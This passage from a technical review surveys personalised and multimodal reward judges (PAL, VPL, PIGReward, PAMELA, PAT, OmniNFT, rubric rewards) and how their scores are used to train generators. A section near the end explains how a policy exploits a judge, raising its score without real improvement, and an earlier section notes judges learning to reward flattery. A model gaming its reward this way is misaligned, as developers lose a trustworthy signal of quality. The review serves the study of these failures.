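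A developer can test a judge by adding a known fault, such as delaying a dog's bark by half a second, and checking whether the judge both lowers its rating and names the delay as the reason. If the rating falls but the judge gives another reason, it has detected the fault without explaining it correctly. If neither the rating nor the explanation changes, rewriting the rubric is unlikely to help, and the judge needs better audio input or more training on timing.

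## Inferring a preference the user has not stated

A written criterion works well when users can say what they want. In one item from Jin and colleagues' benchmark, a 3D sword must have a clearly green and brown handle, which a user can easily put in writing. The voice a user would like an assistant to have is harder to describe. A listener may pick the same voice every time without noticing that it is lower and slower than the others.

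*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) argues that people don't put all their preferences into a prompt. It doesn't test whether users could have described the rest, and some may not have bothered.

A reward model can learn a user's unstated preferences from their past choices. The developer uses each user's choices to fit a short list of numbers that represents that person's taste. The score $r(x,y)$ then becomes $r_u(x,y)$, where $u$ is the user.

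### PAL and ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) is based on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. The model represents each response and each user's ideal as points in a space. A user tends to prefer whichever of two responses is closer to their ideal.

PAL (short for pluralistic alignment) learns the space from data and builds every user's ideal point from a few shared prototypes. In the version called PAL-A, the probability that user $u$ prefers response $y_A$ to $y_B$ is

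$$P_u(y_A \succ y_B) = h\left(\|f(x,y_B)-f(a_u)\|^2 - \|f(x,y_A)-f(a_u)\|^2\right), \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

where $f$ is a neural network that places responses in the space, $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the prototypes and $a_u$ is the user's ideal point. The weights $w_{u,k}$ are never negative and add up to 1. The function $h$ turns the difference in squared distance into a probability, and the Bradley-Terry function $\sigma$ is one possible choice. Only the weights differ between users.

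Suppose the space has two dimensions, warmth of colour and amount of detail, and $f$ leaves the coordinates unchanged. The prototypes are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A user with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has an ideal point at (2, 1). Picture A is at (2, 2) and picture B, which has warmer colours, is at (3, 2). Their squared distances from the ideal point are 1 and 2, so the user prefers A with probability $\sigma(2-1) \approx 0.73$. Another user, with weights 0, 0.75 and 0.25, has an ideal point at (3, 1). The distances swap, so this user prefers A with probability of only about 0.27.

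PAL can start a new user at the average of the known users. If that average were (2.5, 1), the two pictures would be equally close to it and the judge would score them equally. If the user then chooses A, that is evidence that their ideal lies on the cooler side of 2.5. Each further comparison similarly narrows the area where the ideal could lie. Since $f$ and the prototypes stay fixed, the developer has only $K-1$ free numbers to estimate.

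When $f$ is linear, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in the conference version of *PAL* that, with enough users to learn the shared parts, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes rather than the number of coordinates that describe a response. The saving could be large, because a language model may use a thousand coordinates while PAL uses two prototypes.

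A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so it can represent a user who wants vivid colours in a poster and muted ones in a portrait. It replaces distance with a measure of how closely the direction of the response vector matches that of the ideal.

### How many comparisons PAL needs

For text, the 2025 paper used summaries of Reddit posts and two groups of users. The majority preferred longer summaries, and the minority preferred shorter ones. PAL received ten comparisons from each new user.

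| Method | Accuracy, known users | Accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL-B, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, language model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

With 20 comparisons, PAL was about as accurate for new users as for known ones. Its 36-point lead over personalised DPO on new users is less impressive than it looks, because that method treats all new users alike.

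The test is also much easier than learning a real taste. The labels follow summary length, so anyone who knew the rule could identify a user's group from one comparison. People can also easily state this preference by asking for a short summary.

Results for real annotators are much weaker. On the original human labels for Reddit summaries, the 2024 paper reports 59.3% accuracy with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so extra prototypes gave almost no benefit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the annotators worked under strict guidelines and the organisers kept only those who agreed with them well enough. Alternatively, the model's representation of a summary may have left out whatever the annotators disagreed about.

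The image results have a similar weakness. On pairs from Pick-a-Pic that did not overlap with earlier training data, PAL reached 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, and trained only 6.3 million parameters instead of nearly a billion. But Chen and colleagues write that PAL beats the best earlier judges even with one prototype, which gives every user the same ideal. The improvement is therefore evidence that PAL is an efficient judge, but not that it personalises successfully. Users also agreed on 94% of the training pairs that more than one of them had labelled, which left little disagreement to learn.

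The team created disagreement by adding colour filters to the pictures and simulating one group that liked red tones and another that liked blue. PAL scored 95.2%, while a shared judge scored 75.4%. PAL can clearly separate groups when the difference between them is simple and strong.

### Variational preference learning

PAL gives each user a single point, even after only two or three choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, keep track of the uncertainty as well. In their method, VPL, a network called an encoder reads a user's answers and outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$ that represents the user. The judge then scores responses with $r(x,y,z)$. Training maximises

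$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^{+},z)-r(x,y^{-},z)\right)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution for this user and $p$ a standard starting distribution. The first part rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second pulls $q$ towards the starting distribution, which discourages extreme conclusions from a few answers. A new user needs no further training, because the encoder can read the answers directly.

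The team simulated users who ranked chatbot answers by a single quality, and removed pairs on which all the users agreed. A small VPL judge used between two and eight answers per user. With two users, one concerned with helpfulness and the other with honesty, it scored 74.8% and an ordinary Bradley-Terry judge scored 49.8%. With four users, each concerned with a different quality, the scores were 61.5% and 53.5%. VPL's advantage fell from 25 percentage points to 8, so good results with two sharply different users are weak evidence of how it would perform with a large population.

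VPL also uses its uncertainty to choose what to ask, looking for the set of questions whose answers should reduce that uncertainty most. In another test, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four pets but rank the middle two in opposite orders, so only a question about the middle two can show which user is answering. In a simulated robot task, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many. Real people sometimes answer carelessly or change their minds, so VPL would probably need to ask them more questions.

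### Personalised image judges

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) represents a user in words instead of numbers. Its judge, PIGReward, writes reasons why the user might have preferred each image they chose in the past. It then uses these reasons to write criteria for that user and scores two new images against them. A person can read the criteria, but the reasons behind them are guesses made after the choice.

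On PIGBench, a test made from 75 users' rankings, PIGReward scored about 85%, while GPT-4o scored 68% with the same kind of history. Most PIGBench scores are exact fractions of 106, so the test probably contains about 106 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 7 points. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison than the ordinary judges, some of which have implausible results. For example, HPS v2 scored 6.65% on a choice between two Pick-a-Pic images, which suggests a problem in how the test handled ties.

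Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from roughly 200 people, 15 per image. Their judge, PAMELA, combines the image and prompt with a learned vector for each user and details such as the user's age, gender and nationality. For a new user, it uses ratings of 15 images to find the five known users with the most similar tastes, then blends their vectors. With this method it ranked pairs of images correctly 66.3% of the time, only two percentage points above HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user.

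They also tested PAMELA on pairs that users ranked in opposite orders. A judge that ranks each pair the same way for everyone can average only 50% on these, as with the two explanations of superposition. PAMELA scored 61.4% for known users and 55.2% for new ones. The known users had typically rated hundreds of images, so even a long history gave the judge only a modest ability to predict where one person's taste differs from another's. This result is the most informative of the group because recognizing general image quality can't raise the score.

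The newest system, PAT, has a more efficient way of using a short history. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, started with about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, and compressed them into 50 dimensions. A shared network scores each image on these dimensions, and a user's overall score is

$$r_u(x,y) = \lambda_u^{\top}s(x,y), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u$$

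where $s(x,y)$ contains the 50 scores, $G$ the weights common to all users and $b_u$ the user's departures from them. A penalty keeps $b_u$ small unless the user's choices support a large departure. With few choices, the judge therefore stays close to the general preference.

PAT predicted about 77% of held-out choices by 631 real Pick-a-Pic users, compared with about 69% for a version that used the same weights for everyone. That gain is larger than PAMELA's, but it may not come entirely from differences in taste. Pick-a-Pic users write their own prompts, so if one person mostly requests portraits and another landscapes, their weights may partly describe what makes a good portrait or landscape. Asking both people to judge the same pairs would separate the two effects.

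The systems above all handle text, images or simulated robot tasks, and there is very little comparable work on generated sound, video or 3D objects. One obstacle is the lack of data that records several choices by the same person. Another is listening time, since 20 comparisons of two ten-second clips take nearly seven minutes. A reward model fitted to one person's taste in voices would be useful, but there is no good evidence yet of how many choices it would need.

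### Stated and inferred preferences compared

A user can state a preference in one sentence, but inferring it requires them to make 10 to 20 comparisons or more. If the developer records choices that people make anyway, this takes almost no extra effort. Asking users to comment on examples is a compromise. Maerten and colleagues describe an earlier system, ViPer, in which users comment once on a set of sample images and a language model extracts their likes and dislikes. Reacting to a picture is probably easier than describing one's taste from scratch.

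Stated preferences are easier to correct than inferred ones. A researcher who no longer wants simple explanations can change a stated criterion at once. If a judge inferred that preference from past choices, perhaps ones made while helping a child with homework, the researcher may have to make many new choices before the old ones lose their influence. Few users could find the mistake in a preference stored as 50 weights. Written criteria like PIGReward's could let them find it, and they could then correct it if the judge follows the edited criteria.

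Inferring preferences raises more serious privacy concerns than asking users to state them. People know what they have disclosed when they type a criterion, but a record of their choices may reveal an age group, religion or state of mind they never meant to share. PAL and PAT need no demographic details, which is an advantage over PAMELA. PAT's user vector is small enough to store on a phone, although the developer would still need some users' choices to train the shared parts of the model.

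Criteria expressed in words transfer between media better than PAT's weights for colour and composition, which have no meaning for sound. An omni-modal judge can apply "calm and uncluttered" to a picture or a piece of music, though probably less accurately to the music. A sensible approach is to infer such a criterion from the user's choices in one medium, let the user correct it, and then apply it in another. Nobody appears to have tested this on generated sound.

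### Which preferences a user should not override

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) list benefits of personalisation, such as greater usefulness and less dominance by one culture, and risks such as profiling, reinforced bias and exploitation of vulnerable people. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. Their 2023 preprint proposed a three-level scheme in which users personalise a system within limits set by law and by the organisation providing it.

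Later work on inference makes these limits harder to apply. Chen and colleagues argue against designers deciding in advance which qualities matter and prefer to learn them from people's choices. This is a good way to learn taste, but choices alone don't distinguish taste from harm. In Poddar and colleagues' test, one simulated user values honesty, and the judge learns to rank answers for the other by helpfulness, even when a less honest answer wins. People also click on flattery they would never ask for, so a judge that learns from clicks may reward it even though the user never decided they wanted it.

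Poddar and colleagues reply that blending conflicting objectives is also dangerous because it leaves models vulnerable to jailbreaks, as Siththaranjan and colleagues measured. Separating the objectives may help a developer see the conflict, but it doesn't settle which should take priority when a particular user prefers the harmful answer.

One way to enforce a safety limit is to apply it separately from the personal score. Suppose a harmful answer scores 4 based on a user's history and a safe one scores 1. Subtracting a safety penalty of 2 from the harmful answer still leaves it ahead, 2 to 1. If a separate judge, the same for every user, first removes answers that break the limit, no personal score can bring them back, though the judge can still make mistakes.

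PAL also unintentionally limits which preferences it can represent, because every ideal point must be a mixture of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for new users whose tastes lie outside that range. This limit may exclude a harmless but rare taste while allowing a harmful preference that was common in the training data, so it can't replace a limit that someone has chosen and can defend.

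If developers make that choice, a few people again decide for everyone, though on a smaller scale. Leaving it to users ignores people outside the conversation, such as the target of a threatening message. The division in Kirk and colleagues' preprint is reasonable if the shared limits are few, public and open to challenge. Users can then decide matters that affect only them, such as colour or the pitch of a voice. They also need to be able to inspect and delete what a judge has inferred about them, because they can't object to an inferred preference they don't know about.

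## Using these judges to train models

High accuracy on preference pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy. Benchmark pairs often come from different models, but in training the judge has to rank several outputs from the same policy. These tend to be more alike, and Hu and colleagues found them harder to rank. The policy also changes as it trains, so the judge may soon have to score outputs unlike any in its benchmark.

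The effect of a judge's mistakes on training also depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose a judge picks the better of two outputs with probability $p$ and its mistakes are random. On average, each comparison then moves the policy in the right direction with a strength proportional to $2p-1$, which is 0.26 for a judge with 63% accuracy and 0.58 for one with 79%. Because random mistakes average out, a developer could make up for the weaker judge with about five times as many comparisons. More comparisons don't correct systematic mistakes, such as always choosing the brighter picture, and the policy learns them. A benchmark score counts both kinds of mistake together.

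### Turning comparisons into rewards

GRPO and similar algorithms generate several outputs for each prompt and need a reward for every one. The judge can score each output alone, but in Jin and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models were 18 to 29 points less accurate at this than at comparing pairs. Coarse scales also produce ties. If a judge gives all eight clips in a group 4 out of 5, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. These problems are smaller for Bradley-Terry judges, because training on pairs puts their separate scores on a common, continuous scale.

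A developer who wants the accuracy of pairwise judging can convert comparisons into rewards in several ways.

| Method | Calls for 8 outputs | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score each output alone | 8 | A score for each output |
| Compare every pair | 28 | Share of comparisons won |
| Compare each output with a fixed reference | 8 | Win or loss |
| Run a knockout tournament | 7 | One winner |
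| Rank all outputs in one call | 1 | A full ranking |

Comparing every pair of outputs gives the most information, but it takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls for $n$ outputs. Comparing each output with a fixed reference takes only $n$ calls, but the reference stops being useful once every output beats it. Ranking all the outputs in one call, as RewardAnything does, is practical for text but harder for video, because with eight outputs the judge would have to process eight clips at once.

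Pairwise judges also tend to favour one position, and swapping the order to check for this doubles the number of calls. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found that, on pairs of generated images, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 91.7% of the time in the original order and 61.5% with the images swapped. So it chose the same position both times on at least 30% of the pairs. If the order is random, this bias adds noise to training but doesn't favour any kind of image.

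### One generalist judge or several specialised ones

A developer can use one judge for everything or combine the scores of several narrow ones. The best argument for specialised judges is that each can be small and can measure something a general model misses. In Liang and colleagues' study of video with sound, an older automatic measure tracked human ratings of synchronisation better than Qwen3-Omni did for both generators. In Jin and colleagues' tests on generated videos, two specialised judges beat the best general-purpose model when ties were excluded. UnifiedReward chose the correct video 79.8% of the time and PickScore, which was trained only on images, 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for the general-purpose model.

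That advantage may not last as generators improve. HPSv3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score about the same on image pairs from HPSv3's own dataset, at 76.9% and 76.6%. On the newer images in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports 60.2% for HPSv3 and 75.1% for Gemini.

A generalist judge can also assess how the parts of an output work together and apply a criterion nobody planned for. If a user wants a dog's bark to sound as playful as the dog looks, separate scores for picture quality and sound quality don't measure whether the two match. Adding the scores also requires weights, and fixed weights bring back preference rigidity because every user gets the same trade-off between picture and sound.

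### Separate rewards for picture and sound

*OmniNFT* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used several specialised judges to train LTX-2, a 19-billion-parameter model that generates video and sound together. VideoAlign, from the VideoReward project, and HPSv3 scored the video, while AudioBox-Aesthetics scored the sound quality. CLAP scored how well the sound matched the text, and DeSync estimated how far out of sync the sound and picture were.

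The team first generated eight outputs for each of 175 prompts. In nearly half of these 1,400 outputs, the video was better than average for its prompt and the sound worse, or the reverse. In one example, the video's advantage is −0.4 and the sound's is +0.3. Their sum is −0.1, so a single combined reward would push the model away from both the poor video and the good sound.

LTX-2 has one branch for video and another for sound, so OmniNFT gives each branch its own advantage:

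$$\tilde A_v = A_v + A_{av}, \qquad \tilde A_a = A_a + A_{av}$$

where $A_v$ comes from the video rewards, $A_a$ from the sound rewards and $A_{av}$ from synchronisation, which depends on both branches. If $A_{av}$ is 0.2 in the example, the video branch gets −0.2 and the sound branch +0.5. Training then moves the video branch away from this output and the sound branch towards it.

The team refined this in two ways. The branches exchange information, so corrections meant for the video also reach the early layers of the sound branch, which mainly shape the sound. The team weakened those corrections by 10% in the first ten layers. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that produce the sound, such as a speaker's mouth, which they located using the model's own attention.

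The table shows the effect of adding each change in turn. The baseline uses the same rewards but gives both branches one shared advantage. Lower is better only for DeSync.

| Version | Visual quality | Sound quality | Sound matches text (CLAP) | Synchronisation (JavisScore) | Desynchronisation (DeSync) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 2.04 | 5.20 | 0.412 | 0.192 | 0.569 |
| Shared advantage | 3.21 | 5.52 | 0.428 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
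| Separate advantages | 3.26 | 5.40 | 0.430 | 0.199 | 0.322 |
| Plus weaker video corrections | 3.25 | 5.92 | 0.438 | 0.209 | 0.334 |
| Plus extra weight on sound sources | 3.33 | 5.72 | 0.445 | 0.220 | 0.269 |

The shared advantage alone accounts for about 91% of the gain in visual quality. Separate advantages mainly improve synchronisation, and without the other changes they slightly lower sound quality. The increase in sound quality from 5.40 to 5.92 is surprisingly large for a 10% change in some of the corrections, and the paper gives no margins of error.

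VideoAlign, CLAP and DeSync served as both rewards and test measures, so their improvement partly shows that training optimised its rewards. JavisScore is better evidence because it wasn't a reward, and it rose from 0.192 to 0.220. A separate measure of whether sound and video match in content rose from 0.232 to 0.262. The match between video and text, which had no dedicated reward, did not improve on either of two measures.

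These measures are all automatic and may not reflect what listeners like, as Liang and colleagues found with the production-quality score from AudioBox-Aesthetics.

### Rubrics as a reward for generated images

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* trains image generators and editors with a general-purpose judge that follows a written rubric. For each labelled pair of images, a model writes five candidate rubrics explaining why people preferred one image. Another model call checks whether each rubric leads to the right choice, and the system revises or discards those that fail. A language model then merges the rest into one rubric per task. This process needs as few as 100 labelled pairs.

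During training, the policy makes two images for a prompt and the judge compares them in one call. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −0.1. The table shows each judge's accuracy on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, without and with the rubric, and the scores of the policies trained with that judge. GenEval and TIIF test whether generated images match their prompts, and GEdit-Bench tests editing.

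| Judge used in training | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on edited images | GenEval | TIIF | GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | – | – | 0.66 | 71.1 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6% → 62.7% | 59.2% → 65.5% | 0.74 | 74.9 | 7.66 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% → 74.7% | 73.8% → 77.5% | 0.78 | 76.2 | 7.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1% → 78.9% | 77.4% → 79.2% | 0.80 | 76.9 | 7.85 |

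More accurate judges produced better policies on every measure, including four more prompt-following and editing scores not shown here. This is the clearest evidence that accuracy on pairs carries over to training, although it comes from only three judges. GenEval checks images with an object detector, so the gains on it don't depend on the judge's scores.

The returns from using a stronger judge diminish, however. For generated images, training with the weakest judge produced between 57% and 68% of the improvement that the strongest did, depending on the benchmark. For edited images it produced less than 40%, perhaps because the starting model was already strong and the remaining differences were subtle.

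The paper's main experiments show that this system works, but not how much the rubric adds to training, because they don't include a policy trained with the same judge and no rubric. The rubric's effect on accuracy is clearer, though its size is somewhat uncertain. In two experiments on the same image dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.7 and 3.3 points with the rubric.

Using twenty candidate rubrics per pair instead of one raised the smallest judge's score from 69.8% to 74.4%. Adding human-curated examples with reasons raised Gemini's average score over both image orders from 78.3% to 90.8% and cut the gap between the orders from 28 points to 9. A gain this large from a fixed set of examples needs independent confirmation.

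Merging the candidates into one rubric also holds the reward to a fixed standard for each task. This standard is easier to read than a scalar judge's, but just as rigid.

### Rubrics for answers about images

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each question to train a model that answers in text. Frontier models write the criteria, each with a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and mark some as essential. The model being trained generates 32 answers to each question. Qwen3-VL-30B then scores each answer three times, giving no, partial or full credit on each criterion, and the system keeps the median score. This takes 96 calls per question, whereas comparing every pair of answers once would take 496.

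The scores serve only to select pairs for DPO. The preferred answer must meet nearly all the essential criteria, the rejected one must clearly fail some, and their total scores must differ by at least a set margin. No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

With the rubrics, the judge's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 71.7% to 74.8%, about level with GPT-5.4 at 74.9%. Over 90% of the net gain came from VL-RewardBench and the first Multimodal RewardBench, while accuracy on a third benchmark fell by 1.6 points. Asking the judge to reason without a rubric lowered its average to 69.2%. The comparison with GPT-5.4 overstates the smaller model's ability, since stronger models had already worked out what a good answer should contain.

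The team then trained the same policy on pairs chosen using either the rubric or a coarser signal based on the outcome.

| Policy | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Pairs chosen by outcome | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Pairs chosen with rubrics | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

Unlike the image experiment, this one varies only the method of choosing pairs, and the difference is almost 7 points. The rubric method also includes rules about margins and repeated answers, so the criteria may not account for the whole difference. On a larger in-house benchmark, removing the rules about essential criteria lowered the trained policy's score from 61.0 to 58.4, and removing the limit on repeated answers lowered it to 59.3. How a developer uses a judge's scores can therefore affect the trained model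 as much as a few points of judge accuracy.

On the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues report a gain of 8.7 points over a model told to answer concisely. Most of this gain reverses the drop caused by the instruction. The original model scored 59.5, the instruction lowered its score to 52.4, and training raised it to 61.0, only 1.5 points above the original.

### How a policy exploits a judge

A policy can exploit a judge without intending to cheat, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their scores. In the solution given earlier, the policy's probability of an output is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from a constant shared by all outputs. Suppose a judge can't detect that a dog's bark comes half a second late, and that clips with this fault score 0.2 higher because their pictures are sharper. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of these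 clips relative to well-timed ones by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. If the pictures were equally sharp, training wouldn't change how common the late barks are. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* makes the related point that training is unlikely to correct a fault the judge fails to detect.

The shared-advantage baseline in *OmniNFT* may show mild reward exploitation. DeSync, which was used as a reward, improved by 28%. JavisScore, which also measures synchronisation but was not a reward, fell slightly from 0.192 to 0.185. This would fit a model that had learned to improve its DeSync score without synchronising sound and picture any better. However, the fall is small enough to be chance, and both measures improved with Zhang and colleagues' full method.

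Li and colleagues' experiment with the judge trained on POVID shows the harm from a text shortcut more clearly. Selecting answers with that judge gave worse results than no selection, even though no policy was trained on its scores.

A judge can also apply a criterion too literally. If the criterion is a wagging tail, a policy could get full marks for constant wagging, even while the dog is asleep. The closest measured example in these studies is the poor results from choosing pairs by outcome. A signal that counts only the final answer can reward a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the coarse signal, though they didn't test whether lucky guesses caused it.

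Written criteria may make exploitation easier to notice, because a developer can read what the judge rewards. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* rates its method's risk of exploitation as low, but its main experiments don't measure this. A direct test would track the judge's score and human ratings throughout training and look for the point where only the score keeps rising. Where human ratings are too expensive, a measure kept out of the reward, like JavisScore, allows a weaker version of the test.

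Developers can also use a judge without training on it. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* uses the video judge SG-PVR to pick the best of eight clips from an unchanged generator, and reports that the chosen clips match complex prompts better. This limits exploitation of the judge, since it can only choose among clips the generator already makes, but the developer must generate eight clips every time.

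### Training across all five media

None of these studies trains a policy across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects using criteria written in users' own words. *OmniNFT* covers video and sound with fixed rewards, and the two rubric studies cover images and text answers about images. Jin and colleagues built a judge that accepts all five media and free-form criteria, but their main experiments test it on benchmarks and don't use its scores to train a policy.

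Earlier work addressed either multiple modalities or varied preferences. *Align Anything* tuned models on preferences over text, images, audio and video, but used the same criteria for every user. The chatbot Janus learned from 197,000 different system messages, but only in text.

In a convincing experiment, a developer would train one policy on prompts paired with opposing criteria in each medium. The people who wrote the criteria would then judge whether the outputs changed as they wanted. For generated sound, the developer would first need a better judge or many more comparisons.
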